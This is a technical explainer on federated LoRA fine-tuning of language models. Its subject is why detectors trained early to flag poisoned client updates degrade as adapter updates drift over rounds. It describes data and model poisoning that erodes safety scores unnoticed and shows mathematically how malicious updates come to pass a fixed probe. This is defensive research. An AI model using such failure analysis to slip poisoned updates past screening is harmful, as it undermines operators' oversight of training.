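# Drift of adapter updates over many federated rounds and its effect on fixed detectors

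## Federated fine-tuning with adapters and the detectors that screen client updates

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which merges them and sends out the new model for another round. With a large language model, clients usually train only a small add-on, called an adapter, because training the whole model would take too much memory and bandwidth.

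Because some clients may be hostile, a server can screen incoming updates with a detector, a classifier that labels each one benign or malicious. The detector can be trained on labelled updates collected before the run or in its first rounds. But the shared model changes every round, so clients in round 80 start from a different model than clients in round 1 did. A detector with fixed parameters then has to classify updates unlike its training examples, even if nobody's data has changed and nobody is trying to evade it.

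### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure, federated averaging. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global parameters $W^{(t)}$. It picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them those parameters. Client $i$ then runs stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on a batch of examples) over its own data and ends at $W_i^{(t)}$. The client update is the difference between where the client ended and where it began:

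$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = W_i^{(t)} - W^{(t)}$$

The server averages the updates, weighting each client by its number of training examples $n_i$, and adds the average to the global model:

$$W^{(t+1)} = W^{(t)} + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, \Delta_i^{(t)}$$

McMahan and colleagues note that updates are specific to improving the current model, so the server has no reason to store them after use. They consider this a privacy benefit, but it is also a reason for caution when building a detector, because each update is a displacement from a particular starting point, which changes the next round. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) reports that typical image-classification and word-prediction tasks take up to 10,000 rounds to converge, and that clients continue to update a federated model after it has converged and been deployed.

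### The LoRA adapter and what a client uploads

The usual adapter for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for ordinary, centralized fine-tuning. It leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ untouched and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + sBA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\; s = \alpha / r$$

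The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, while the matrix itself has nearly 16.8 million. Training starts with random Gaussian entries in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and clients in the first round start from exactly the pretrained model. Clients in later rounds start from the adapter the server has merged by then.

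In federated instruction tuning, as *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes it, clients and server exchange only the LoRA parameters. Which of these they exchange depends on the method. *CFLoRA* (Ma, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main variants: FedIT sends both $A$ and $B$, FFA-LoRA keeps the random $A$ fixed for the whole run and trains only $B$, and RoLoRA alternates between $A$ and $B$ from round to round. In *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026), clients train adapters on both the query and value projections of the attention layers but upload only the value adapters. These choices affect screening because a classifier that works on changes in $B$ has no input in a round that trains only $A$.

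Sending both matrices also makes the aggregation inexact. The model uses the product $BA$, but the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately, and Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) point out in *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* that the product of the averages differs from the average of the products. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one client returns $B = 2$ and $A = 0$ while the other returns $B = 0$ and $A = 2$. Each client's product is 0, so the average product is 0. But both factors average to 1, so the merged adapter has a product of 1, which neither client trained. Singhal and colleagues correct this by computing the discrepancy each round and adding it to $W_0$. The nominally frozen base therefore changes during the run too, so a detector faces changes in the base as well as in the adapter.

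### What the server can observe and what a hostile client can do

Federated learning is designed to keep data on the client, so the server works only with parameters. It cannot check whether a client trained on the data it claims to have, or trained at all. Many federated systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that this prevents the server from finding anomalous updates or tracing them to a client. Any detector that scores clients one by one therefore needs access to their individual updates, which weakens privacy because updates leak information about the training data.

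A hostile client can train honestly on corrupted data or alter its update before sending it. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls these data poisoning and model poisoning. The client may aim to make the global model bad at everything, or to change its behaviour only on chosen inputs. Plain averaging offers very little protection against these attacks. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no rule that combines the updates linearly can tolerate even one participant that sends arbitrary vectors, since a large enough vector outweighs all the others.

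For language models, the damage can be hard to notice. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned by federated averaging with and without malicious clients. When a fifth of the clients trained on harmful conversations, a safety score based on pattern matching fell from 90.77 to 60.77, and a safety score from a judge model fell from 75.77 to 20.77. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness, rose from 2.72 to 3.18, so an operator who watched only that score would have seen no sign of the damage.

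### What a detector compares an update with

A detector cannot tell whether an update is malicious from the update's values alone, so it must compare the update with something else, here called its reference. The choice of reference largely determines how the detector's performance changes over many rounds.

A detector can screen client updates with a boundary learned beforehand. Tao and colleagues' LoRA-Probe is a linear classifier fitted to labelled LoRA updates from the first ten rounds of simulated training, then kept fixed for a hundred-round run. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, also rely on material that the defender prepares. They use a reference model based on a public dataset, together with an auditor model that detects malicious updates. A learned boundary has the advantage that it can score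 a client in isolation, without an honest majority in the round or a record of the client's past.

The other clients of the same round can also serve as the reference. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, gives each update a score equal to its summed squared distance from its nearest neighbours:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_j - \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

$N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to update $i$, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the largest number of malicious ones the server allows for. Krum is strictly a merging rule, because the server keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest, but the server can also use the same distances to flag outliers. The rule needs enough updates to give each one neighbours. For example, each update has five neighbours when there are ten updates and three possible attackers, but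 none when there are three updates and one possible attacker.

A third approach compares each client with its own past behaviour. *FLDetector* (2022) is the best-known example. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), it predicts a client's model from historical models and flags the client if the actual model diverges from the prediction over several rounds. A record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, since Li and colleagues describe clients that act honestly for a while and then become malicious. Sampling also gives the server fewer observations of each client. If a server draws three of ten clients per round, each client appears on average once every 3.3 rounds, and in a federation of millions of phones the gap could be far longer.

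Finally, the server can compute an update of its own. In the method of Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, the service provider collects a small clean dataset by hand and trains on it in every round, starting from the current global model, just as a client would. Call the result $\Delta_0$. Each client then receives a trust score:

$$\text{TS}_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big)$$

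A client update that points in the same direction as the server's update $\Delta_0$ scores near 1, and one at an angle of 90 degrees or more scores 0. The server also rescales every client update to the length of $\Delta_0$, so that a client cannot gain influence by sending a very large vector. Cao and colleagues report that fewer than 100 clean examples were enough on image and activity-recognition tasks, as long as their distribution did not differ too much from that of the clients' data. A hundred examples may not represent the conversations of a language model's users equally well.

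Of these four references, the learned boundary is the most likely to become outdated, because ordinary rounds don't update it. Comparisons with the other clients, or with a server-computed update, are made anew each round from the current global model, so a movement that all benign updates share largely cancels out. A client's history falls in between, because it grows each time the client participates but its latest entry may be many rounds old. Fixed thresholds can become outdated with any of the four. If an operator decides in round 5 that a Krum distance above some number is suspicious, that number can be wrong by round 50 even though the distances are current.

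### Detection rates and precision

Benign clients pay for a detector's mistakes as well. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* observes that existing detectors often classify benign clients as malicious, particularly when different kinds of attack occur together. Three measures describe these errors. Write TP for malicious updates that the detector flags, FN for malicious ones it misses, FP for benign ones it flags and TN for benign ones it passes. Then:

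$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign updates that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged updates that really are malicious. Only precision depends on how common malicious updates are. If that share is $\pi$,

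$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious updates and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. With no change to the detector, its precision falls from 90% when half the updates are malicious to about 79% when 30% are and about 69% when 20% are.

Precision varies even more when rounds are small. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server samples three clients per round, 35 of the 120 possible draws contain no malicious client. In almost 30% of rounds, then, every flag is a false alarm, and precision is zero, or undefined if nothing is flagged. A curve of precision over rounds therefore reflects both the detector's quality and which clients were sampled, and a fall in precision could come from more missed attacks, more false alarms or both. Telling these apart also requires the true and false positive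 rates.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A classifier is reliable only to the extent that the cases it classifies resemble those it was trained on. Each update has features $x$ and a label $y$, either benign or malicious. The resemblance can fail in three ways.

The inputs may change: $P(x)$ moves while a given $x$ still means what it meant. Suppose the clients' learning rate falls during the run and all updates become shorter. A detector that uses length as a feature then meets values outside its training range. (LoRA-Probe scales every feature vector to unit length, which removes this particular problem and leaves it exposed to changes of direction.)

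The share of malicious clients, $P(y)$, may change while benign and malicious updates each look as before. Tao and colleagues trained their probe on data with 50% malicious clients and ran it in federations with 20% to 50%. If the score is well calibrated at 50%, a score of 0.8, the threshold they used, means odds of four to one that the client is malicious. At 20%, the same evidence gives even odds, or a score of 0.5. An operator who knows the new share can correct the score with arithmetic alone.

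A change in $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and label, is the worst case. LoRA-Probe takes only changes in $B$ as input, and Tao and colleagues assume that clients initialize their adapters with the same random seed as in the probe's training. With a different $A$, the same change in $B$ produces a different change in the product $BA$, and so in the model's behaviour. A change in $B$ that came from harmful data under one seed might therefore come from harmless data under another. Adjusting the threshold cannot fix this, so the classifier needs new labelled examples.

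### Update drift and client drift

Update drift is a change in the distribution of client updates over rounds, and it can occur even when the clients' data stay the same. It can involve both a shift in the detector's inputs and a change in what those inputs mean. The two are hard to tell apart because the detector's operator usually has no labels during the run.

The federated-learning literature more often discusses client drift, which is different from update drift. Client drift happens within a single round, when clients start from the same global model and end up far apart because their data differ. Ma and colleagues argue that clients' LoRA factors diverge further from their common mean when local datasets are less alike and when each client takes more local steps. In the notation above, client drift is the spread of $\Delta_i^{(t)}$ across clients $i$ at a fixed round $t$, and update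 drift is the movement of that whole distribution as $t$ increases.

Client drift and update drift can each occur without the other. If all clients held identical data, client drift would shrink to the noise of random batches, but their updates in round 80 could still differ greatly from those in round 1. A run of a single round can have severe client drift but, by definition, no update drift. Client drift spreads benign updates out, which is a problem mainly for detectors like Krum that rely on honest clients sending similar updates. Update drift can move benign updates across a detection boundary set earlier, even when the clients' updates are similar to one another.

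## Theory: why the same data produce different adapter updates in later rounds

In LoRA, a client's update depends on the adapter it starts from as well as on its data. By the chain rule, the change in $B$ depends on the current $A$, and vice versa. The chain-rule formulas are exact for plain gradient descent, but most clients that train language models use Adam, an optimizer that rescales every step and adds another complication.

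### The gradients of the two adapter matrices

Take the adapted weight $W = W_0 + sBA$ and let $G$ be the gradient of the client's loss with respect to $W$. $G$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when the matching weight increases. If the client changes $B$ by a small amount $dB$ and $A$ by $dA$, then $W$ changes by $s(dB\,A + B\,dA)$ to first order, and the loss changes by

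$$\langle G,\; s\,dB\,A + s\,B\,dA \rangle = \langle sGA^\top,\, dB \rangle + \langle sB^\top G,\, dA \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up". The factors paired with $dB$ and $dA$ are the two gradients:

$$\nabla_B L = s\,G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A L = s\,B^\top G$$

*LoRA-Pro* (2024) and *A Riemannian Geometry for Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) use the same pair, apart from notation. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $B$ by $-\eta s\,GA^\top$, so if $A$ differs between round 5 and round 50, $B$'s update differs too, even when $G$ is the same.

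It helps to see what $G$ contains. For each token $j$, the layer receives an input vector $x_j$, and training sends back an error signal $\delta_j$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. $G$ is the sum of the products $\delta_j x_j^\top$, which gives

$$G A^\top = \sum_j \delta_j (A x_j)^\top$$

With rank 8, $A$ compresses an input of 4,096 numbers to eight, and $B$'s gradient combines the errors with those eight numbers. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues derive this for a broad class of losses in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024). Holding $A$ fixed projects the layer's inputs onto a small space but leaves the target outputs unchanged, while holding $B$ fixed projects the outputs.

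For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the compressed gradient $GA^\top$ has only one entry for every 512 in $G$. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) characterizes the part of $G$ that is discarded because it affects neither adapter gradient. It consists of all matrices whose columns are perpendicular to the columns of $B$ and whose rows are perpendicular to the rows of $A$, and it accounts for 99.6% of the dimensions. Which dimensions are discarded depends on the current $A$ and $B$. Two datasets can therefore produce the same update in one round and different updates in a later round, if the difference between their gradients lies entirely in the discarded part in the first round but not in the later one.

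The formula also limits the possible sources of drift in Tao and colleagues' LoRA-Probe, whose features are the changes in $B$ in the first transformer layer. They report 3.41 million trainable parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, which matches rank-8 adapters on only the query and value projections of all 32 layers. In the first layer, these projections take their input from the token embeddings, which LoRA leaves frozen, so a given token has the same $x_j$ in every round. For a fixed set of training examples, any drift in the probe's features must then come from $A$ or from the error signals, which pass back through later layers whose adapters change every round.

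### The first step of the first round

LoRA training usually starts with $B = 0$. Then $B^\top G = 0$, so the first step leaves $A$ where it is and moves only $B$. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) works out the resulting change in the model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes $W$ by $-\eta G$, and LoRA changes it by

$$-\eta s^2\, G A_0^\top A_0$$

where $A_0$ is the random starting matrix. $B$ is no longer zero after this step, so $A$ begins to move at the second.

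This makes the first round unusual. In every later round, clients start from the merged $B$, which is not zero, so $A$ changes from the first local step. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) analyzes centralized training that starts with both matrices non-zero, and finds that $A_0$ then restricts the update on the input side and $B_0$ on the output side. Federated clients are in a similar position from round 2 onward, except that their starting matrices come from the previous merge. A detector training set drawn heavily from round 1 would therefore overrepresent starting conditions that don't occur in later rounds.

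An operator can also start with $A = 0$ and a random $B$. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) lists both initializations as common choices. With $A = 0$, the two matrices swap roles, and a detector that works on changes in $B$ receives a vector of zeros for the first step. Zhu and colleagues found that the choice barely affects final quality, with average scores on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, ranging only from 87.3 to 87.8. *The Impact of Initialization* (2024) argues in response that they may not have tuned the learning rate well for each choice, and that the two lead to fundamentally different training dynamics. For a detector, the dynamics matter more than the final score because it classifies updates during training.

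### An example with a rank-one adapter

A case small enough to compute by hand shows how a turning $A$ can defeat a fixed detector. This is an illustration with invented gradients, and no experiment measured these angles. Let $W$ be a 2 × 2 matrix and give the adapter rank one, so that $B$ is a column of two numbers and $A$ is a row of two numbers, $A = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The angle $\theta$ is how far $A$ has turned since the detector's training. Benign data always produce the identity matrix as their gradient, and malicious data always produce the matrix that swaps the two coordinates:

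$$G_{\text{ben}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{mal}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting $\eta s = 1$ for simplicity, the two changes in $B$ are

$$\Delta B_{\text{ben}} = -\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta \\ \sin\theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta B_{\text{mal}} = -\begin{pmatrix} \sin\theta \\ \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

At $\theta = 0$ these are $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. A linear probe with weights $(1, -1)$ separates them, with a score of 1 for the malicious update and −1 for the benign one. If the probe stays fixed while $A$ turns, the malicious update scores $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ and the benign update scores the negative of that.

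| Angle of $A$ | Benign change in $B$ | Malicious change in $B$ | Malicious score | Benign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| 20° | (−0.94, −0.34) | (−0.34, −0.94) | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 45° | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−0.71, −0.71) | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |

At 90° the probe misclassifies every case, although neither $G$ has changed. Scaling the updates to unit length changes nothing, because they already have length 1.

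Retraining the probe helps only at some angles. At 90° it solves the problem completely, since the new probe only has to reverse the signs of the old weights. At 45° the two changes in $B$ coincide, so no classifier that takes only $B$ as input can separate them, however recent its training data. Between 0° and 45° the old weights remain the best, because the difference between the two updates still lies along $(1, -1)$ and is only shorter. The fall from 1 to 0.60 is a loss of information in $B$ that new labels would not restore.

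The 45° case is less alarming than it looks, though, because if two clients hold the same $A$ and make the same change to $B$, those changes affect the model in the same way. The probe therefore misses no harm done through $B$ in that step. The malicious data can still act through $A$. If $B = (b_1, b_2)$, benign data change $A$ by $-(b_1, b_2)$ and malicious data change it by $-(b_2, b_1)$. A detector that also took the changes in $A$ as input could tell the two clients apart unless $b_1 = b_2$.

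$B$'s updates can change direction even when the model stays the same. Swapping two rows of $A$ and the two matching columns of $B$ leaves the product $BA$ unchanged, so the model's outputs and $G$ are also unchanged, but the matching columns of $B$'s gradient are swapped. A linear probe assigns a separate weight to each entry of the gradient, so it would score the two cases differently. A new random seed changes $A$ far more than a row swap does, which explains why LoRA-Probe needs the seed from its own training. Tao and colleagues also fix the initial LoRA parameters for all clients, partly to keep the statistics of the updates consistent from run to run, but $A$ can still change during a run.

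### Changes in the gradient as the model learns

$G$ does not stay constant in a real run either. In *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the framework on which Tao and colleagues built their experiments, each client lowers the negative log-probability of the response tokens in its data. A token that the model already predicts well contributes little to this loss or its gradient.

Zhu and colleagues' formula for logistic regression shows this directly. With $A$ fixed, the step on $B$ is proportional to

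$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)(A x_i)^\top$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and $p_i$ contains the model's predicted probabilities. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, that token's error is 0.9. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, the error is 0.1.

The update changes direction in later rounds because models learn easy examples first, so errors on different examples shrink by different factors. Suppose a client's data contain common phrases that push $B$ in one direction and specialist terms that push it in a perpendicular direction, and both start with an error of 0.9. The update then points midway between the two directions, at 45°. Later the error on common phrases is 0.1 and the error on specialist terms is 0.7. The update has shrunk from 1.27 to 0.71 and turned by about 37° toward the specialist terms. Scaling the update to unit length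 removes the change in length but not the turn. It would remove the whole change only if all errors shrank by the same factor, because the update would then keep its direction.

Scaling can also magnify noise. Each local step uses a small random batch, which adds a random component to the update. If the common component has length 1 and the random one is perpendicular to it with length 0.1, the update's direction is off by about 6°. If the common component falls to 0.1 and the noise stays the same, the error grows to 45°. Dividing each update by its length makes them equally long, so the detector can no longer use length to identify the one with much less signal.

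### Harmful data that the global model has absorbed

Malicious gradients change for the same reason when harmful updates get past the detector. The global model learns from these updates and its errors on harmful examples shrink, so the next malicious client's gradients are smaller. Gradients from a benign client whose data contain refusals of harmful requests become larger, because the model's errors on those refusals have grown.

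Logistic regression gives an exact result for this case. Suppose a malicious and a benign client train on the same prompt, the malicious client toward a harmful answer and the benign client toward a refusal, and the model gives the harmful answer probability $p$. The malicious client pushes toward the harmful answer with strength $1 - p$, and the benign client with strength $-p$. The gap between these values is always 1, but both fall as $p$ rises. At $p = 0.1$ they are 0.9 and −0.1, so a threshold halfway between them is 0.4. At $p = 0.6$ they are 0.4 and −0.6, so the malicious update is exactly on the old threshold. If $p$ rises further, the detector classifies the malicious update as benign. A server that knew how far the values had moved could restore the separation by shifting the threshold.

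Scaling updates to unit length reduces the decline in this push but doesn't eliminate it, because an actual update also contains the effects of many other tokens. If the push were the whole update, scaling would leave only its sign and remove the problem. But if the malicious client's update also has a component of 0.5 from ordinary conversational style, at a right angle to the harmful one, the harmful component of the scaled update falls from 0.87 at $p = 0.1$ to 0.62 at $p = 0.6$.

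The example probably exaggerates the shift in benign updates, since Tao and colleagues drew benign and malicious examples from different datasets and the two groups rarely answer the same prompts. Even without shared prompts, missed attacks can make later ones harder to detect, because each malicious update that passes makes the next one look a little more ordinary. There may also be a mismatch in the other direction. If the simulation behind the probe's training data, in which half the clients were malicious, merged all their updates, its global model absorbed harmful data faster than a well-defended one would.

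### Learning-rate decay

Many training runs lower the learning rate over time, and Tao and colleagues give this decay and the changing global model as reasons for the drift. In a single step of gradient descent, the learning rate multiplies the whole update by one number, so scaling the update to unit length removes that effect exactly.

Clients take several steps per round, ten in Tao and colleagues' experiments. After two steps, the total change in $B$ is

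$$\Delta B = -\eta s\,\big(G_0 A_0^\top + G_1 A_1^\top\big), \qquad A_1 = A_0 - \eta s\,B_0^\top G_0$$

where the subscripts count local steps within the round. The second term differs from the first because the first step has moved both the model and $A$, by amounts proportional to $\eta$. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the main part of the update and quarters the correction. The direction changes slightly, and scaling does not remove this remainder.

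Learning-rate decay should have little direct effect on LoRA-Probe, which scales its features to unit length. Its indirect effect may even be favourable, since a lower rate means that the global model and its $A$ change less between rounds. Tao and colleagues name both decay and the changing model as causes without separating them, but the algebra suggests that the changing model matters more. A detector that uses the raw length is affected by decay and by other settings too. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* notes that learning rate, rank, initialization and multiplier jointly determine the size of a LoRA update, so a length threshold from one configuration may fail in another even if the learning rate is the same.

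### The effect of the Adam optimizer

Adam does not follow the gradient directly. It keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) writes its step as

$$\eta \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}$$

with a separate division for every entry and a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by ten multiplies the numerator by ten and the denominator by almost exactly ten, so the step hardly changes. Adam thus does much of the work of unit-length scaling before the server receives anything. It also means that a falling loss need not produce shorter updates.

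Because Adam divides each entry separately, its update points in a different direction from the gradient. At the first step after a fresh start, standard Adam moves every entry with a non-zero gradient by about $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size. A gradient of (3, 1) points about 18° from the first axis, while Adam's step points 45° from it. Small entries therefore gain influence, including those that are mostly noise. Scaling the finished update to unit length doesn't restore the original proportions.

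Adam makes the problem much worse in the rank-one example. At any angle strictly between 0° and 90°, both entries of both gradients are positive, so Adam moves both entries of $B$ by the same amount for either client. The two updates therefore coincide as soon as $A$ begins to turn, not only at 45°. This result depends heavily on having only two dimensions. With tens of thousands of entries, two different gradients will rarely have the same signs throughout, and a linear probe can still find a pattern. But a gradual change in $A$ can flip the sign of a small gradient entry, and Adam turns that flip into a full-sized change in the update.

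The averages $m$ and $v$ can also differ between clients. The server sends out only the adapter, so a client must either restart these averages each round or reuse the ones from the last round it joined, which may be many rounds ago. This choice changes the update even when the data and the starting adapter are the same.

### Averaging A and B separately

The merge itself also moves the point from which clients start. The error that Singhal and colleagues identified in averaging $A$ and $B$ separately has a simple form for $n$ clients with equal weights, with bars for averages:

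$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i B_i A_i - \bar{B}\bar{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (B_i - \bar{B})(A_i - \bar{A})$$

The right-hand side is a covariance. It is zero if all clients return the same $A$ or the same $B$, and it tends to grow when clients end the round far apart in both. The error shifts the model from which all clients train in the next round, so client drift within a round can contribute to update drift across rounds.

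Singhal and colleagues measured this error on RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, using rank-one adapters. The error was larger after ten local epochs than after three, as expected from the covariance, and larger in the query matrices than in the value matrices. It was also larger in early layers than in deep ones, which is a problem for a probe that uses the first layer. But the error fell consistently over the rounds, so it is unlikely to explain why a detector gets worse late in a run, unless displacements from the early rounds persist. These experiments split the data at random among three clients, and errors could be larger in a federation with more varied data.

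Scaling updates to unit length does not remove the effect, because the error changes the model at which clients compute $G$, which can change the direction of their updates. FedEx-LoRA, Singhal and colleagues' correction to $W_0$, sends out the same averaged $A$ and $B$ as ordinary averaging. The next round's $B$ updates therefore depend on the same $A$ with or without the correction, and only $G$ differs.

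The FedEx-LoRA paper also tests reinitializing both matrices after every merge and putting the whole learned change into $W_0$. If the server reused the original random $A$ each time, the projection would stay constant for a detector. But RoBERTa-base, a smaller model of the same family, averaged only 53.46 on six tasks with reinitialization, compared with 84.39 with FedEx-LoRA.

### How far A turns

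The rank-one example assumed that $A$ turns by tens of degrees, but there is evidence that real adapters turn much less. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large repeatedly and compared the learned matrices. Runs on four different tasks ended with similar $A$ matrices when they started from the same $A$, while runs that started from different random $A$ matrices ended with dissimilar ones even on the same task. $B$, by contrast, was similar across five runs on one task and dissimilar across tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that $A$ extracts features from the input and $B$ uses them to produce the desired output. *TLoRA* (2026) treats this asymmetry as established and cites earlier work in which training with $A$ frozen performed comparably to ordinary LoRA.

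Their similarity measure, canonical correlation, compares the spaces that two matrices span and ignores how each matrix arranges its rows or columns within that space. Two $B$ matrices can be very similar by this measure and still have quite different entries, so the result does not conflict with LoRA-Probe's need for a fixed seed. For the same reason, the result cannot rule out rearrangements of $A$ that would matter to a probe. *IPA* (2025) used a stricter measure, cosine similarity. It trained adapters on 27 reasoning tasks from one shared seed until the training loss reached zero, and found that the learned $A$ matrices had changed little.

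Even a small angle may matter, however. A row of $A$ with 4,096 random entries of typical size 1/64 has length about 1. If all rows of $G$ point along a single direction $v$ of length 1, this row affects $B$'s gradient only through its component along $v$, which is typically about 1/64 because a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given one. Moving the row by 1/64 along $v$ turns it by less than one degree but can double this component or cancel it. $A$ tends to move in such directions because its gradient, $sB^\top G$, is a combination of the rows of $G$. If the components of all eight rows grow by the same factor, scaling to unit length removes the change. Adam makes unequal factors more likely because it moves large and small components by similar amounts.

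How fast $A$ moves depends on the learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that Adam changes each entry of $A$ by roughly the learning rate per step. The number of steps $A$ needs to move well away from its starting point is therefore the initial size of its entries divided by the learning rate. (LoRA+, a variant that raises the learning rate only for $B$, lengthens this time.) With entries of 1/64 and Tao and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00005, the move takes about 310 steps, or 31 rounds of ten steps. But if $v$ is spread evenly over the 4,096 inputs, and every step moves each entry in the direction that increases the component along $v$, that component doubles in about five steps, or half a round.

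Both figures assume that successive steps point in the same direction. Steps with alternating signs cancel each other, a falling learning rate slows the movement, and the merge averages out changes that differ across clients. The algebra is therefore consistent with anything from a large shift in $B$'s updates within the first round to almost none in a hundred rounds. Measuring the angle of $A$ alone would not show how large the shift is. An experimenter would have to record the products $Ax_j$ for real inputs, along with the error signals, over the rounds of a run.

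## Measurements of how client updates change between rounds

Researchers have measured how client updates change during training for purposes such as saving bandwidth, setting privacy limits and choosing which LoRA matrix clients should share. No published study appears to have tracked the direction of clients' LoRA updates from round to round over a full federated run, so the evidence on drift is indirect. Much of it compares neighbouring rounds or different clients, but whether a detector trained at the start of a run still works at the end depends on how far the updates have moved by then.

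### How small turns add up

If the average benign update turns by 1° each round, always in the same direction, it will be at a right angle to its starting direction after 90 rounds. The cosine similarity between neighbouring rounds would still be 0.9998, which looks like no change.

If each turn goes in a random direction, the turns add up much more slowly than turns in the same direction, because in a space with many dimensions a random turn is almost perpendicular to the earlier ones. The expected cosine similarity after $n$ turns of angle $\theta$ is $(\cos\theta)^n$, which is 0.986 (an angle of about 9.5°) for 90 turns of 1° and 0.25 (about 75°) for 90 turns of 10°.

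Neighbouring updates can also differ a lot without any drift. Suppose each update consists of one fixed component plus fresh batch noise of the same length. Any two updates then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, whether they are one round apart or ninety.

| Pattern of change | Angle after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 90 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady turn of 1° | 1° | 10° | 90° |
| Random turns of 1° | 1° | 3.2° | 9.5° |
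| Random turns of 10° | 10° | 31° | 75° |
| Fixed direction plus equal noise | 60° | 60° | 60° |

Updates can therefore be similar in consecutive rounds yet change a lot over the whole run, or differ from round to round with no overall change. Consistency over a few rounds may be enough for a detector like FLDetector, which predicts a client's model from its recent history, but not for one whose parameters stay fixed after round 10.

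### Gradient directions over a training run

The most direct evidence on long-run change comes from image models. In *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning*, Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of neural network centrally on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and CelebA (faces). They recorded the gradient of each epoch, or pass over the data, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. The number of directions needed for 95% or 99% of the variation was often as low as a tenth of the number of epochs. Gradients from neighbouring epochs were very similar, but gradients from distant epochs were less so. Two of the 24 experiments departed from this pattern and showed inconsistent overlaps.

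The low-rank result is compatible with large changes in gradient direction. A 90° turn needs only two dimensions, and with ten principal directions, gradients could pass through ten mutually perpendicular directions over 100 epochs. Principal component analysis also gives longer vectors more weight. If gradients late in a run are a tenth as long as early ones, each contributes only a hundredth as much variation, so a large late turn could fit inside the unexplained 1% or 5% unless the analyst first scales the gradients to equal length.

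Azam and colleagues also ran a federated test with 100 workers. Each worker compared its new gradient with the last one it had sent in full. If the angle between them was small enough, the worker sent only a single number, which the server used to rescale the old gradient. On CIFAR-10, a limit of about 13° cut communication by 55% and lowered accuracy by 4%, while a limit of about 6° cut communication by 22% with almost no drop in accuracy.

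These savings give a rough estimate of how fast the updates turned. Sending a single number uses almost no bandwidth, so the savings should roughly equal the share of updates that stayed within the limit. This means about 45% of updates had turned by more than 13° from a gradient that was usually only a few rounds old, and about 78% had turned by more than 6°. This is fast change, but an unknown part of it is batch noise. The test can't separate noise from drift because it compares each gradient only with a recent one, not with the gradient from round 1.

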